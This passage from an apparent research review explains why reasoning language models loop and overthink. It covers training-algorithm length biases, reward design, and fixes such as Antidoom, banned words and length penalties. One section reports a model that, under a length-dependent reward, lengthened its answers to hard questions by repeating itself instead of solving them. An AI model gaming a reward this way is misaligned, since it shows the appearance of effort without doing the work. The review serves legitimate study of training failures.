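To test whether this head start mattered, the researchers first trained Llama to imitate solutions containing such behaviors, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. It improved just as much when all the example solutions were wrong. When the examples contained only placeholder text of the same length, it stayed at 30% to 35%, so longer outputs alone were not enough.

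When the examples included four strategies, reinforcement learning made backtracking and checking more common, but setting subgoals and working backward from the target became rarer. Gandhi and colleagues argue that this kind of training can amplify only behaviors that already appear in successful attempts. Checking and backtracking are useful in Countdown, where a player can quickly test one combination after another. But backtracking is also one of the cyclic steps that Pipis and colleagues connect with loops, so making it more common could give a model more chances to start one. Gandhi and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened.

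Late in training, Qwen stopped writing comments such as "which is too high" and just tried one combination after another. A count of checking phrases would have fallen even though the model was still searching.

### R1-Zero's longer responses

Over 10,400 training steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses kept getting longer. DeepSeek counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "but", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000.

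DeepSeek presents the rise of "wait" as a sign that the model was discovering new ways to reason, but a longer response limit may account for part of it. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Some responses that would previously have been cut off in the middle of a check could now finish and earn a reward.

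Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero with its base model on the same 500 problems. The table gives average lengths in characters and excludes responses that hit the length limit:

| Response | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 |
| Not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9 |

If responses grew about eightfold and reflective words five- to sevenfold, R1-Zero may have used these words no more densely than its base model. Much of their increase could therefore come from longer responses, although "wait" is an exception because it started near zero. The comparison is rough because the two measurements come from different sets of responses.

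The extra checking also wasn't always useful. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes checked itself and collected 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, responses with self-checking were no more accurate than those without it. This doesn't prove the checks were useless, since a model may check itself more when an attempt is already going badly.

### How GRPO can favor long wrong answers

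R1-Zero's responses could have grown because longer reasoning solved more problems. But part of the growth in such runs could come from the arithmetic of GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used to score each response against the others in its group. In the usual version, GRPO spreads this score, called the advantage, evenly over the response's tokens. Leaving aside the limits on how far one update can go, response $i$ changes the model's weights by an amount proportional to

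$$\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t})$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $A_i$ is the advantage, and $\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t})$ is the direction of change that makes token $t$ more likely. Each token's weight is therefore $A_i/|o_i|$. With an advantage of −1, the weight is −0.001 in a response of 1,000 tokens, but only −0.0001 in one of 10,000.

Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favors short correct answers and long wrong ones. Suppose a model has reached a wrong result and can either state it and finish after 1,000 tokens, or write "Wait" and reach an equally wrong answer after 10,000. GRPO discourages finishing ten times as strongly as writing "Wait", so if the model takes each option equally often, it becomes more likely to write "Wait". If both answers were correct, it would become more likely to finish early.

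Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, correctly object that a longer response also has more tokens to add up, and the weights in both examples do add up to −1. But the decision to finish is made at a single token, so only that token's weight matters there.

Fatemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. A finished response ends with a marker that makes the software stop generating text. Penalizing a wrong response makes the marker less likely at that point, so the model tends to keep writing. This effect doesn't depend on dividing by length.

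To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B with ordinary GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a version that removes the division by response length. Responses grew with both, so the division can't explain all the growth. But with ordinary GRPO, they kept growing after the gains in reward had slowed, and wrong answers ended up much longer than with Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

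The bias probably explains less of the growth in R1-Zero's responses. It should make correct responses shorter, yet they grew as much as incorrect ones. Some of that growth may have come from solving harder problems, which need longer solutions. R1-Zero's training may not even have had the bias, because the GRPO formula in the main text of *DeepSeek-R1* scores each response as a whole and doesn't divide by its length.

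Other experiments may have the same problem, including some that didn't use GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, and found that all of them divided by response length, although PPO's definition doesn't require it. One was part of verl, the software Gandhi and colleagues used for their Countdown runs. Growth in response length during such runs isn't good evidence by itself that a model has learned that thinking longer helps.

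### Longer responses without any success

PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward from the text so far. It then gives each token its own advantage, based on how the prediction changes. Fatemi and colleagues analyzed the common case in which the model gets a reward only at the end of a response of $T$ tokens. Let $R$ be the difference between that reward and the network's last prediction. PPO passes this difference back through the response, multiplying it by a factor $\lambda$, usually 0.95, at each step. If the earlier predictions barely changed, the token at position $t$, counting from 0, has an advantage of about

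$$A_t\approx\lambda^{T-1-t}R$$

In a long response, these advantages add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, or $20R$. Dividing by the number of tokens gives an average loss of

$$L\approx-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

For a wrong answer with $R=-0.5$, this is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer responses when answers are wrong and shorter ones when they are right.

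PPO can only change the probabilities of tokens the model has already written, so it can't lower this loss by choosing a length directly. A lower loss means training discourages those tokens less, not that it rewards length. The factor $\lambda$ also concentrates the penalty near the end of the response. A token 100 places before the last gets only 0.6% of the last token's penalty. When a response finishes with a wrong answer, training therefore mainly discourages the tokens that state the answer and end the response.

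Fatemi and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as the responses grew longer, which they regard as direct evidence for their theory. But because the reward was always the same, the second network could have learned to predict −0.5, which would shrink $R$, and therefore the loss, even if responses stayed the same length. The more important result is that responses grew longer even though longer thinking never led to a correct answer and a higher reward.

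Reinforcement learning can shorten responses when a model already solves the training problems some of the time. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on three sets of four AIME problems, with average solve rates of 16% to 37.5% before training. In every set, accuracy rose and responses got shorter with both PPO and GRPO. Reinforcement learning may lengthen responses mainly when a model fails often or starts with short responses.

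*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* gives some support to the second possibility. Training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate 50,000 traces distilled from DeepSeek-R1 increased its average response on AIME 2024 from 2,202 to 15,507 tokens before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy further, while the length of its responses fluctuated or fell. In a version that started reinforcement learning with much shorter responses, they grew steadily longer.

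### From hard problems to trivial ones

These mechanisms don't directly explain why a reasoning model writes hundreds of words about 2 plus 3. If $k$ of a group's $N$ responses are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the GRPO advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{N-k}}$$

When every response in a group is correct, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. GRPO then neither rewards nor discourages extra checking, even if one answer to 2 plus 3 takes 40 tokens and another takes 900.

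Many developers also add a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model, which can affect response length even when the advantages are zero. In a small experiment, Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on four unsolvable problems. The advantages were all zero, yet the responses collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. The researchers suspect that short responses received a smaller penalty. Such a collapse is less likely when training on thousands of varied problems, because many groups contain both right and wrong answers.

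Overthinking on trivial questions could carry over from harder ones, since the same weights produce both kinds of response. The best support for this comes from a run that made responses shorter. Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on just eight hard MATH problems, then tested it on other questions:

| Test set | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
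|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4,842 | 1,965 | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,104 | 6,752 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 | 821 | 40.6% | 53.1% |

A change learned on eight mathematics problems carried over to MMLU-STEM, a very different set of 3,018 multiple-choice questions in science and engineering. A tendency to write at length could presumably spread the same way. The missing test is to train a model only on hard problems, without examples of long reasoning, and measure how much it writes about trivial ones.

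### Rewards that produced repetition or endless checking

Reinforcement learning can produce repetition when the reward depends on length. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both fine-tuned on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. They first gave a reward of 1 for each correct answer, regardless of length. Both models' responses grew until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and at times training accuracy fell to almost zero. The share of responses over the limit stopped rising before it reached 100%, probably because unfinished responses earned nothing.

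Yeo and colleagues don't report how many of these responses were loops. They trained with OpenRLHF, another package that divided by response length, and this division may have contributed to the growth. They say that the developers of Kimi, another reasoning model, also reported unstable response lengths, and that developers have used penalties on length and repetition to control the problem.

They then designed a reward that depended on both correctness and length. A short correct answer earned more than a long correct one, while a long wrong answer lost less than a short wrong one. They wanted to encourage the model to keep thinking when it was likely to be wrong. This reward made training more stable at first. With enough training, however, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively" less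 often, which suggests that it was trying fewer new approaches.

This is direct evidence that a reward can increase repetition. Language models already repeat themselves readily, so the model didn't have to learn repetition from scratch, but the reward favored it. R1-style training has no explicit reward of this kind, but dividing by length penalizes a long wrong answer less than a short one, which could encourage the same behavior more weakly. None of these researchers tested whether it does.

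A reward for visible reasoning can have a similar effect. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* compares two ways of rewarding a model with a checklist, or rubric. In RaR, another language model checks a response against the rubric and combines the results into one score for the whole response. In SRaR, each result affects only the step it applies to. Both also reward the correct final answer.

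The starting model, Qwen3-8B with thinking mode turned off, already looped often by the paper's broad definition but rarely corrected itself. Qwen had trained it to reason, so its loop rate doesn't show how often a base model loops. Many of its supposed loops may also have been harmless, since its looping responses were more accurate than the rest (25.9% against 16.1%), perhaps because the definition includes responses that merely repeat a step heading.

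After RaR training, the loop rate was slightly lower, but training seems to have replaced many of the original loops with a more damaging kind. The model corrected itself far more often, and looping was now associated with failure, with only 24.2% of looping responses correct, compared with 53.4% of the others. In one problem about seating eight people on 16 chairs, the RaR model used 63 self-correction phrases, restarted its calculation repeatedly, and ran out of space without answering.

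The researchers attribute this to a reward that favors visible effort, such as rechecking a result, and applies to the whole response. In a separate sample from the starting model, they found that 18.2% of the steps in responses with correct answers were wrong. A reward for the whole response would reinforce these steps too.

The SRaR model looped much less than the RaR model. It averaged 14.8 self-correction phrases per response, compared with 25.4 for RaR and 0.9 for the starting model. Its looping responses were also correct more often, 42.5% of the time, so some of the repeated checking may have been useful. The comparison supports the idea that finer-grained rewards reduce unproductive checking. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training on correct answers, because the researchers also trained models with GRPO and another answer-based method but published loop rates only for the starting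 model, RaR and SRaR.

### Later training that made loops rarer

Training that includes reinforcement learning can also almost eliminate loops. The loop rate of Liquid AI's small model fell from about 15% to under 1%, mostly during preference training.

Liquid AI designed this stage to target loops. For each prompt, the model generated five responses with random sampling and one with greedy decoding. Another language model scored them, and the highest-scoring response became the good example. If any response looped, it became the bad example, whatever its score.

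In his 2026 talk *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models*, Maxime Labonne, Liquid AI's head of pre-training, said that imitation training barely changed how often the model looped, although the training data contained no loops. This makes sense if loops arise from errors in the model's own output, because imitation training never shows the model what happens after such an error. In preference training and reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses, so training can penalize the loops it enters.

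Labonne argues that a reward for correctness also discourages endless repetition, because a response without a final answer can't receive any reward. But Liquid AI lists "overlong-sample masking" among its techniques, which normally means leaving responses that reach the length limit out of the training update. Wherever the company used this, a loop that ran to the limit would have received no penalty. Neither account gives the prompts, the temperature or the exact definition of a loop used to measure the published rates.

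The eight-problem experiment by Fatemi and colleagues comes closer to testing such a reward without Liquid AI's repetition penalty. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −0.5, and a response without a properly marked answer −1, so failing to finish was the worst outcome. Before this training, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 84.3% on MATH500 at temperature 0.6 but only 70% at temperature 0. Afterward, it scored 81% at both temperatures. On AIME 2024, its score at temperature 0 rose from 13.3% to 23.3%, a difference of only three problems.

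Pipis and colleagues found that the same model looped heavily at temperature 0, so fewer loops are a likely reason for the improvement, but Fatemi and colleagues didn't count the loops. Shorter responses alone would have given the model fewer opportunities to loop.

More reinforcement learning doesn't reliably change how often a model loops. The light training that turned Phi-4-reasoning into Phi-4-reasoning-plus left the loop rate almost unchanged. The effect may depend on whether the reward penalizes unfinished answers, which problems the model trains on, and whether it produces loops during training.

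### Which loops can reinforcement learning reach?

Models loop most on hard problems, where GRPO may provide little training signal. If only correct answers are rewarded and all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every attempt has an advantage of zero, so GRPO doesn't penalize a 30,000-token loop any more than an attempt that finishes with a wrong answer. If 15 attempts at an easier problem succeed and one loops, the loop has an advantage of −3.87, so GRPO discourages it.

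R1-Zero's reward for using the right format partly fills this gap. Suppose eight attempts at an impossible problem finish properly with wrong answers and eight loop until they hit the length limit. The eight that finish earn the format reward and get an advantage of +1, while the looping ones get −1. DeepSeek still reported endless repetition in R1-Zero, so the format reward was evidently too weak to eliminate it.

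Temperature may be one reason. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's training responses at temperature 1, where loops are usually rare, but recommends that users run the R1 models at about 0.6. It also found more repetition with greedy decoding when testing its models. A model can therefore loop at low temperatures but seldom during training, and reinforcement learning can't penalize loops that don't occur in training. Liquid AI generates a greedy response to each prompt, which brings some of these loops into the training data.

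Loops are also difficult to correct once the model has become confident. Fatemi and colleagues give a formula for how strongly an update changes the scores from which a model calculates its token probabilities. If the chosen token has probability $p$ and a single alternative has the rest, the size of this change is proportional to

$$\sqrt{(1-p)^2+(1-p)^2}=\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$$

This is about 0.71 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.0014 when $p$ is 0.999, which is 500 times smaller. For the same advantage, training changes an uncertain choice before the loop much more than a nearly certain token inside it, so it should be better at preventing loops than at making them easier to leave. However, a long loop contains thousands of tokens, and their small effects could add up.

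Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* reports that in an early version of another small model, the most common token to start a loop was "the", at 11.39%. "Alternatively" started 3.22% of loops and "Wait" only 2.56%, so discouraging "wait" would not be enough to prevent loops from starting. Reinforcement learning could make a model much more hesitant without causing most of its verbatim loops.

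## What attempted cures reveal about causes

Developers have tried to stop loops and overthinking by changing how software picks tokens, retraining models on their own loops, rewarding shorter answers and cutting reasoning off early. The failures that remain after a fix are often better evidence of the cause than the fix's success, which shows little on its own.

### Randomness and repetition penalties

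Raising the temperature removes most verbatim loops in both base and reasoning models, but the student models distilled from QwQ-32B still write longer traces than QwQ does, so looping can't explain all of their extra length. Some loops also persist at higher temperatures. When Chen and Wang asked the reasoning model Qwen3-4B for structured output, 59 of 360 responses looped until they reached the length limit at the model's recommended settings, and 24 still did at temperature 1.

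A strong enough loop survives a fixed repetition penalty. Suppose the software lowers a token's score by $D$ and then applies nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. The token is still the only possible choice if its original probability was at least

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ln 9+D)}}$$

This threshold is 0.961 for a penalty of 1 and 0.9945 for a penalty of 3, and the probabilities of tokens in a long loop often exceed both. A fixed penalty of 1 left at least 77% of repeated passages inescapable in ten of the eleven models that Chen and Wang tested.

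A penalty that keeps growing can get a model out of a loop, but it can also impair its reasoning. DRY, a penalty popular with people who run models locally, grows exponentially with the length of the copied passage. At its default settings, it subtracts 1.4 from a token's score after three matching tokens and about 70 after ten. It lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations constantly reuse their own expressions.

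Chen and Wang replaced it with a penalty based on how many times the same token has already followed the same 24 tokens, and accuracy returned to normal. Across five models, only 1 of 1,800 structured responses kept looping until it reached the length limit, compared with 319 at the recommended settings. Loops still appeared in 92 responses, but the models got out of nearly all of them.

This worked on both instruction-tuned and reasoning models, as we would expect if they loop by the same mechanism, though a penalty can break a loop of any origin. The results for Qwen3-4B are more telling. Using both penalties together eliminated all 59 loops that had run to the 3,000-token limit, yet the share of responses in which the model finished reasoning rose only from 62.2% to 65.6%. Some of the loops may have been in the answers, and the limit is short for a reasoning model. Even so, getting a model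 out of a loop evidently doesn't make it reach a conclusion.

### Retraining the token that starts a loop

Antidoom, which Liquid AI published in July 2026, trains a model to avoid starting loops:

1. The model answers prompts that tend to provoke loops, at a low temperature.
2. Software searches the responses for any passage that repeats at least four times and covers at least 60 characters.
3. It finds the token at which the second copy of the passage begins.
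4. It looks up which other tokens the model considered likely at that point and keeps up to 20 of them as alternatives.
5. It reduces the share of examples that involve the most common loop-starting tokens, because suppressing words such as "Wait" and "So" too strongly makes reasoning worse.
6. Training raises the alternatives above the loop-starting token at that one position and keeps the scores of all other tokens nearly constant.

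*Jais 3* gives the loss that its developers used for the last step. If $z_r$ is the score of the loop-starting token, $z_c$ is the score of an alternative, and $C$ is the set of alternatives, it is

$$L=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}w_c\,\ln\left(1+e^{\,2-(z_c-z_r)}\right)$$

The weight $w_c$ falls from 1 to 0 as the alternative's lead grows from 0 to 2, so training stops widening the lead once the alternative is about seven times as likely as the loop-starting token. A second term penalizes changes to other scores. Training ends early, when about 35% of the alternatives outrank the loop-starting token.

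The five most common loop-starting tokens, led by "the", began 24% of the loops that Liquid AI counted. Liquid AI argues that training has made some tokens too likely and that the model falls back on them when it is uncertain. The counts only weakly support this, because "the" is common in any English text and Liquid AI doesn't say how often each token appears outside loops. The method also records only where copying begins, which may be long after the model stopped making progress. If "Wait" led the model back to an earlier step and the repeated passage began with "the", the method would record "the" as the token that started the loop.

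Liquid AI tested its own method, but others have since tried it. The Jais team used it on six models and measured loops on 3,061 prompts held out of training. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, jiguack, tested it on 153 mathematics problems (*qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*).

| Tested by | Model | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid AI | LFM2.5-2.6B, early version | 10.2% | 1.4% |
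| Liquid AI | Qwen3.5-4B, greedy decoding | 22.9% | 1% |
| *Jais 3* | Jais-3-0.9B | 31.1% | 1.2% |
| *Jais 3* | Jais-3-375B | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| jiguack | Qwen3.5-9B, limit of about 32,000 tokens | 57.5% | 34.0% |

The Jais team used the same loop detector for training and testing, so a model that had switched to rewording its loops would have looked cured. jiguack's weaker result may be due to its smaller training set, about 5,400 examples compared with the 20,000 that Liquid AI collects. Accuracy still rose substantially, from 72.5% to 86.9%, and the average response shrank from 15,671 to 8,401 tokens. These figures replace an earlier set, which jiguack withdrew after discovering that 70 of the 100 test problems had also supplied training examples.

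Antidoom doesn't seem to remove the underlying weakness. Liquid AI found that after one round of training, other tokens began to start loops elsewhere, so it recommends further rounds. Training for too long often created new loops. In jiguack's test, 46 problems stopped producing loops and 10 others started. This fits the combined explanation, because stopping some tokens from starting loops leaves others that still can. But none of the three tests started the retrained model partway through a loop to see whether it could escape more easily than before. If it could, Antidoom would have weakened the copying itself, as well as preventing some loops from starting.

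The gains in accuracy also show that loops had prevented models from reaching answers they could otherwise find. Liquid AI's model scored better at higher temperatures before Antidoom but best near temperature 0 afterwards, which suggests that randomness had helped mainly by preventing loops.

Loops can also be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. *DeLoop* trained an agent whose history had to fit into 4,096 tokens, with older steps summarized. Preference training cut the agent's rate of repeated actions from 57.3% to 6.1%, but raised its task completion rate only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Without the loops, it mostly failed in other ways. Training it only to imitate the better actions, without showing it the looping ones as bad examples, left the rate of repeated actions at 37.7%, so the bad examples accounted for much of the reduction in repetition.

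Preference training can cause loops as well as cure them. *TD-DPO* (2026) describes models for autism-therapy dialogue that became more prone to loops after a standard form of preference training. The training had lowered the probability of the token that ends a response, so it could cause loops without rewarding repetition.

### Banning "wait"

If words of doubt cause overthinking, preventing a model from writing them should shorten its reasoning. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* by blocking 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "alternatively" and "check", without retraining the model.

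When words that announce self-checking were blocked, QwQ-32B's average response on AIME 2025 fell from 15,240 to 10,548 tokens, and its accuracy barely changed (66.7% before, 68.0% after). So the model didn't need these words to solve the problems, but they weren't the main source of its length, since 69% of the length remained. In one example, Qwen3-32B derived essentially the same algebra five times in its normal trace. With the words blocked, it still verified its solution, but only briefly.

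Smaller Qwen3 models, made by distillation, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025 when they were blocked from using words such as "wait" and "hmm", while Qwen3-32B, trained with reinforcement learning, lost about 2. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on these words because they learned to reason by imitating text in which the words mark each change of direction. If so, the way a model learned to write "wait" affects whether the word is useful to it. However, the distilled models had only 4 to 14 billion parameters, so size could explain the difference. The blocked list also included everyday words such as "any", "other" and "now", which a small model may have more trouble writing around. A comparison of distilled and reinforcement-trained models of the same size, with only "wait" and "hmm" blocked, would be more convincing.

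Wang and colleagues didn't count loops, so their results bear only on overthinking.

### Rewarding shorter answers

Changing the reward is a more direct test of whether reinforcement learning causes overthinking. An early example comes from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. A wrong answer earned nothing, and a correct answer of $\ell$ tokens earned

$$r=1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-(\ell-\mu)/s}}$$

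where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same question. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90, one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85. A long correct answer therefore always beats a wrong one.

After only 100 training steps, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used about 50% fewer tokens on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, with similar accuracy. On the harder MATH problems it used 30% fewer tokens and lost 1% of its accuracy, and on AIME 2024 it used 16% fewer and became slightly more accurate. The original model wrote more than a page to answer "How much is 1+1?", while the retrained model answered within a few tokens.

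The penalty works well on easy questions because it still separates short answers from long ones when every attempt is correct and a reward for correctness alone gives no signal. GRPO would even exaggerate the difference, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all the answers are correct and their rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1, the shortest gets an advantage of

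$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt{3}$$

however small $\alpha$ is. When Arora and Zanette included this division, length and accuracy both fell sharply. Other developers have also had to limit the pressure for brevity. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, notes that Light-R1's developers capped the reward for short answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training.

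Arora and Zanette's control run is more informative about causes than the penalty is. With $\alpha$ set to 0, the model was rewarded only for correct answers, and its responses to MATH and AIME problems still became shorter. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports the same for other small models, although its training limited responses to 4,096 tokens, which would itself favor brevity. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had learned to reason only by imitation, so its excess length can't have come from its own reinforcement learning. It may have copied the habit from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Arora and Zanette also suggest that their training problems may have been too easy to require long answers.

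*Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) provides better evidence that training lengthens answers to easy questions. It selected questions that a model always answered correctly before training. Although these questions gave GRPO no signal, the model's answers to them grew longer, and so did its answers to easy test questions outside the training data. Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common in answers to both easy and hard questions, as one would expect if the habit carries over from hard problems. Imitation training also lengthened the answers, so the effect isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

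To counteract it, Wu and colleagues truncated long responses during training, but only when all 32 responses to a question were correct. They cut off any response at three standard deviations above the average length, which usually removed its final answer, so it was marked wrong. If one response in a group loses its reward this way, its advantage is −5.57. They truncated fewer than 0.5% of responses.

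With the full method, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's average response on AIME 2024 fell from 15,498 to 5,151 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 52.2%. Without the cutoff for long answers, training still reduced the average to 6,879 tokens, with 51.5% accuracy, so about five sixths of the reduction came from something other than the cutoff. The general limit of about 8,000 tokens during training may have contributed, since a response that reached the limit before giving an answer would have earned no reward. Some of the tokens saved may also have been loops, which Wu and colleagues didn't count.

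### Stopping the model early

Software can also cut the reasoning short. When a model seems to have settled on an answer, for instance because several trial answers agree, the software inserts the marker that normally separates reasoning from the final answer. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that some models then kept reasoning in the answer, often with more uses of "Wait", and later wrote the marker again themselves.

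With two different stopping methods, this happened in 34% and 23% of QwQ-32B's responses and in 16% and 28% of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's, but in fewer than 3% of responses from Qwen3-14B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. In a closer look at R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, it never happened when the model ended its reasoning by itself, and it was most common when the software cut the most. The method that cut this model's reasoning by 45% therefore reduced its total output by only 14%.

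Koh and colleagues suspected that the model paid too little attention to a marker it hadn't written. When they increased attention to the marker, the rate for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B under one method fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, but QwQ's fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%. QwQ also wrote a second marker in 60% of responses when the software skipped the reasoning phase entirely, which the other models almost never did. They conclude that QwQ learned this pattern in training. It couldn't have inherited the pattern from a base model whose training data never included the marker.

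Some of the continued reasoning was useful. On the MATH problems where R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had continued, increasing attention to the marker lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%, evidently because the software stopped the model too soon on some of them.

Forcing an answer only when the token budget runs out avoids this problem. jiguack tried this on 49 AIME problems, using Qwen3.5-9B without Antidoom training. The model had failed to finish 22 of them. When the software supplied the opening words of a final answer, the model got 8 of the 22 right and answered most of the others incorrectly. In those 8 cases, it could already produce the correct answer and had failed only to stop and give it.

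### From cure to cause

A reward or a round of retraining can suppress both inherited habits and ones that training created, so its success doesn't show where a habit came from. The Jais models, for example, looped in an average of 8.2% of responses before they were trained to imitate example responses and 13.8% afterwards. Antidoom then lowered the rate to 1.2%. That drop was more than twice the increase from imitation, so much of the looping that Antidoom removed was present before the imitation training.

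A cure is better evidence of a cause when researchers know what the model was trained on. In the star-graph experiments, Pipis and colleagues had written the training walks themselves. When a slightly larger gap between good and bad choices removed the loops, they could therefore be confident that small errors had caused the loops. Developers rarely know this much about a real model's training data.

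A more decisive experiment would apply the cure before the suspected cause. Researchers could use Antidoom on a base model with no reasoning traces in its training data until it rarely looped, and then make three copies. They would train one on more ordinary text, one to imitate reasoning traces, and one with reinforcement learning for correct answers, then compare how often each looped at the same temperature and response length. If loops returned only in the copies that had learned to reason, reasoning training would be creating them. If loops returned just as often after ordinary text, next-token training would be enough to cause them. Researchers could also give every copy the same half-finished loop to test whether any of the training had made loops harder to leave.

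The Jais team accidentally ran part of this experiment when it continued pretraining small K2 Horizon models already treated with Antidoom. Afterwards, the smallest model looped in 30.0% of responses, but the training data mixed ordinary text with reasoning traces, so either could have brought the loops back.
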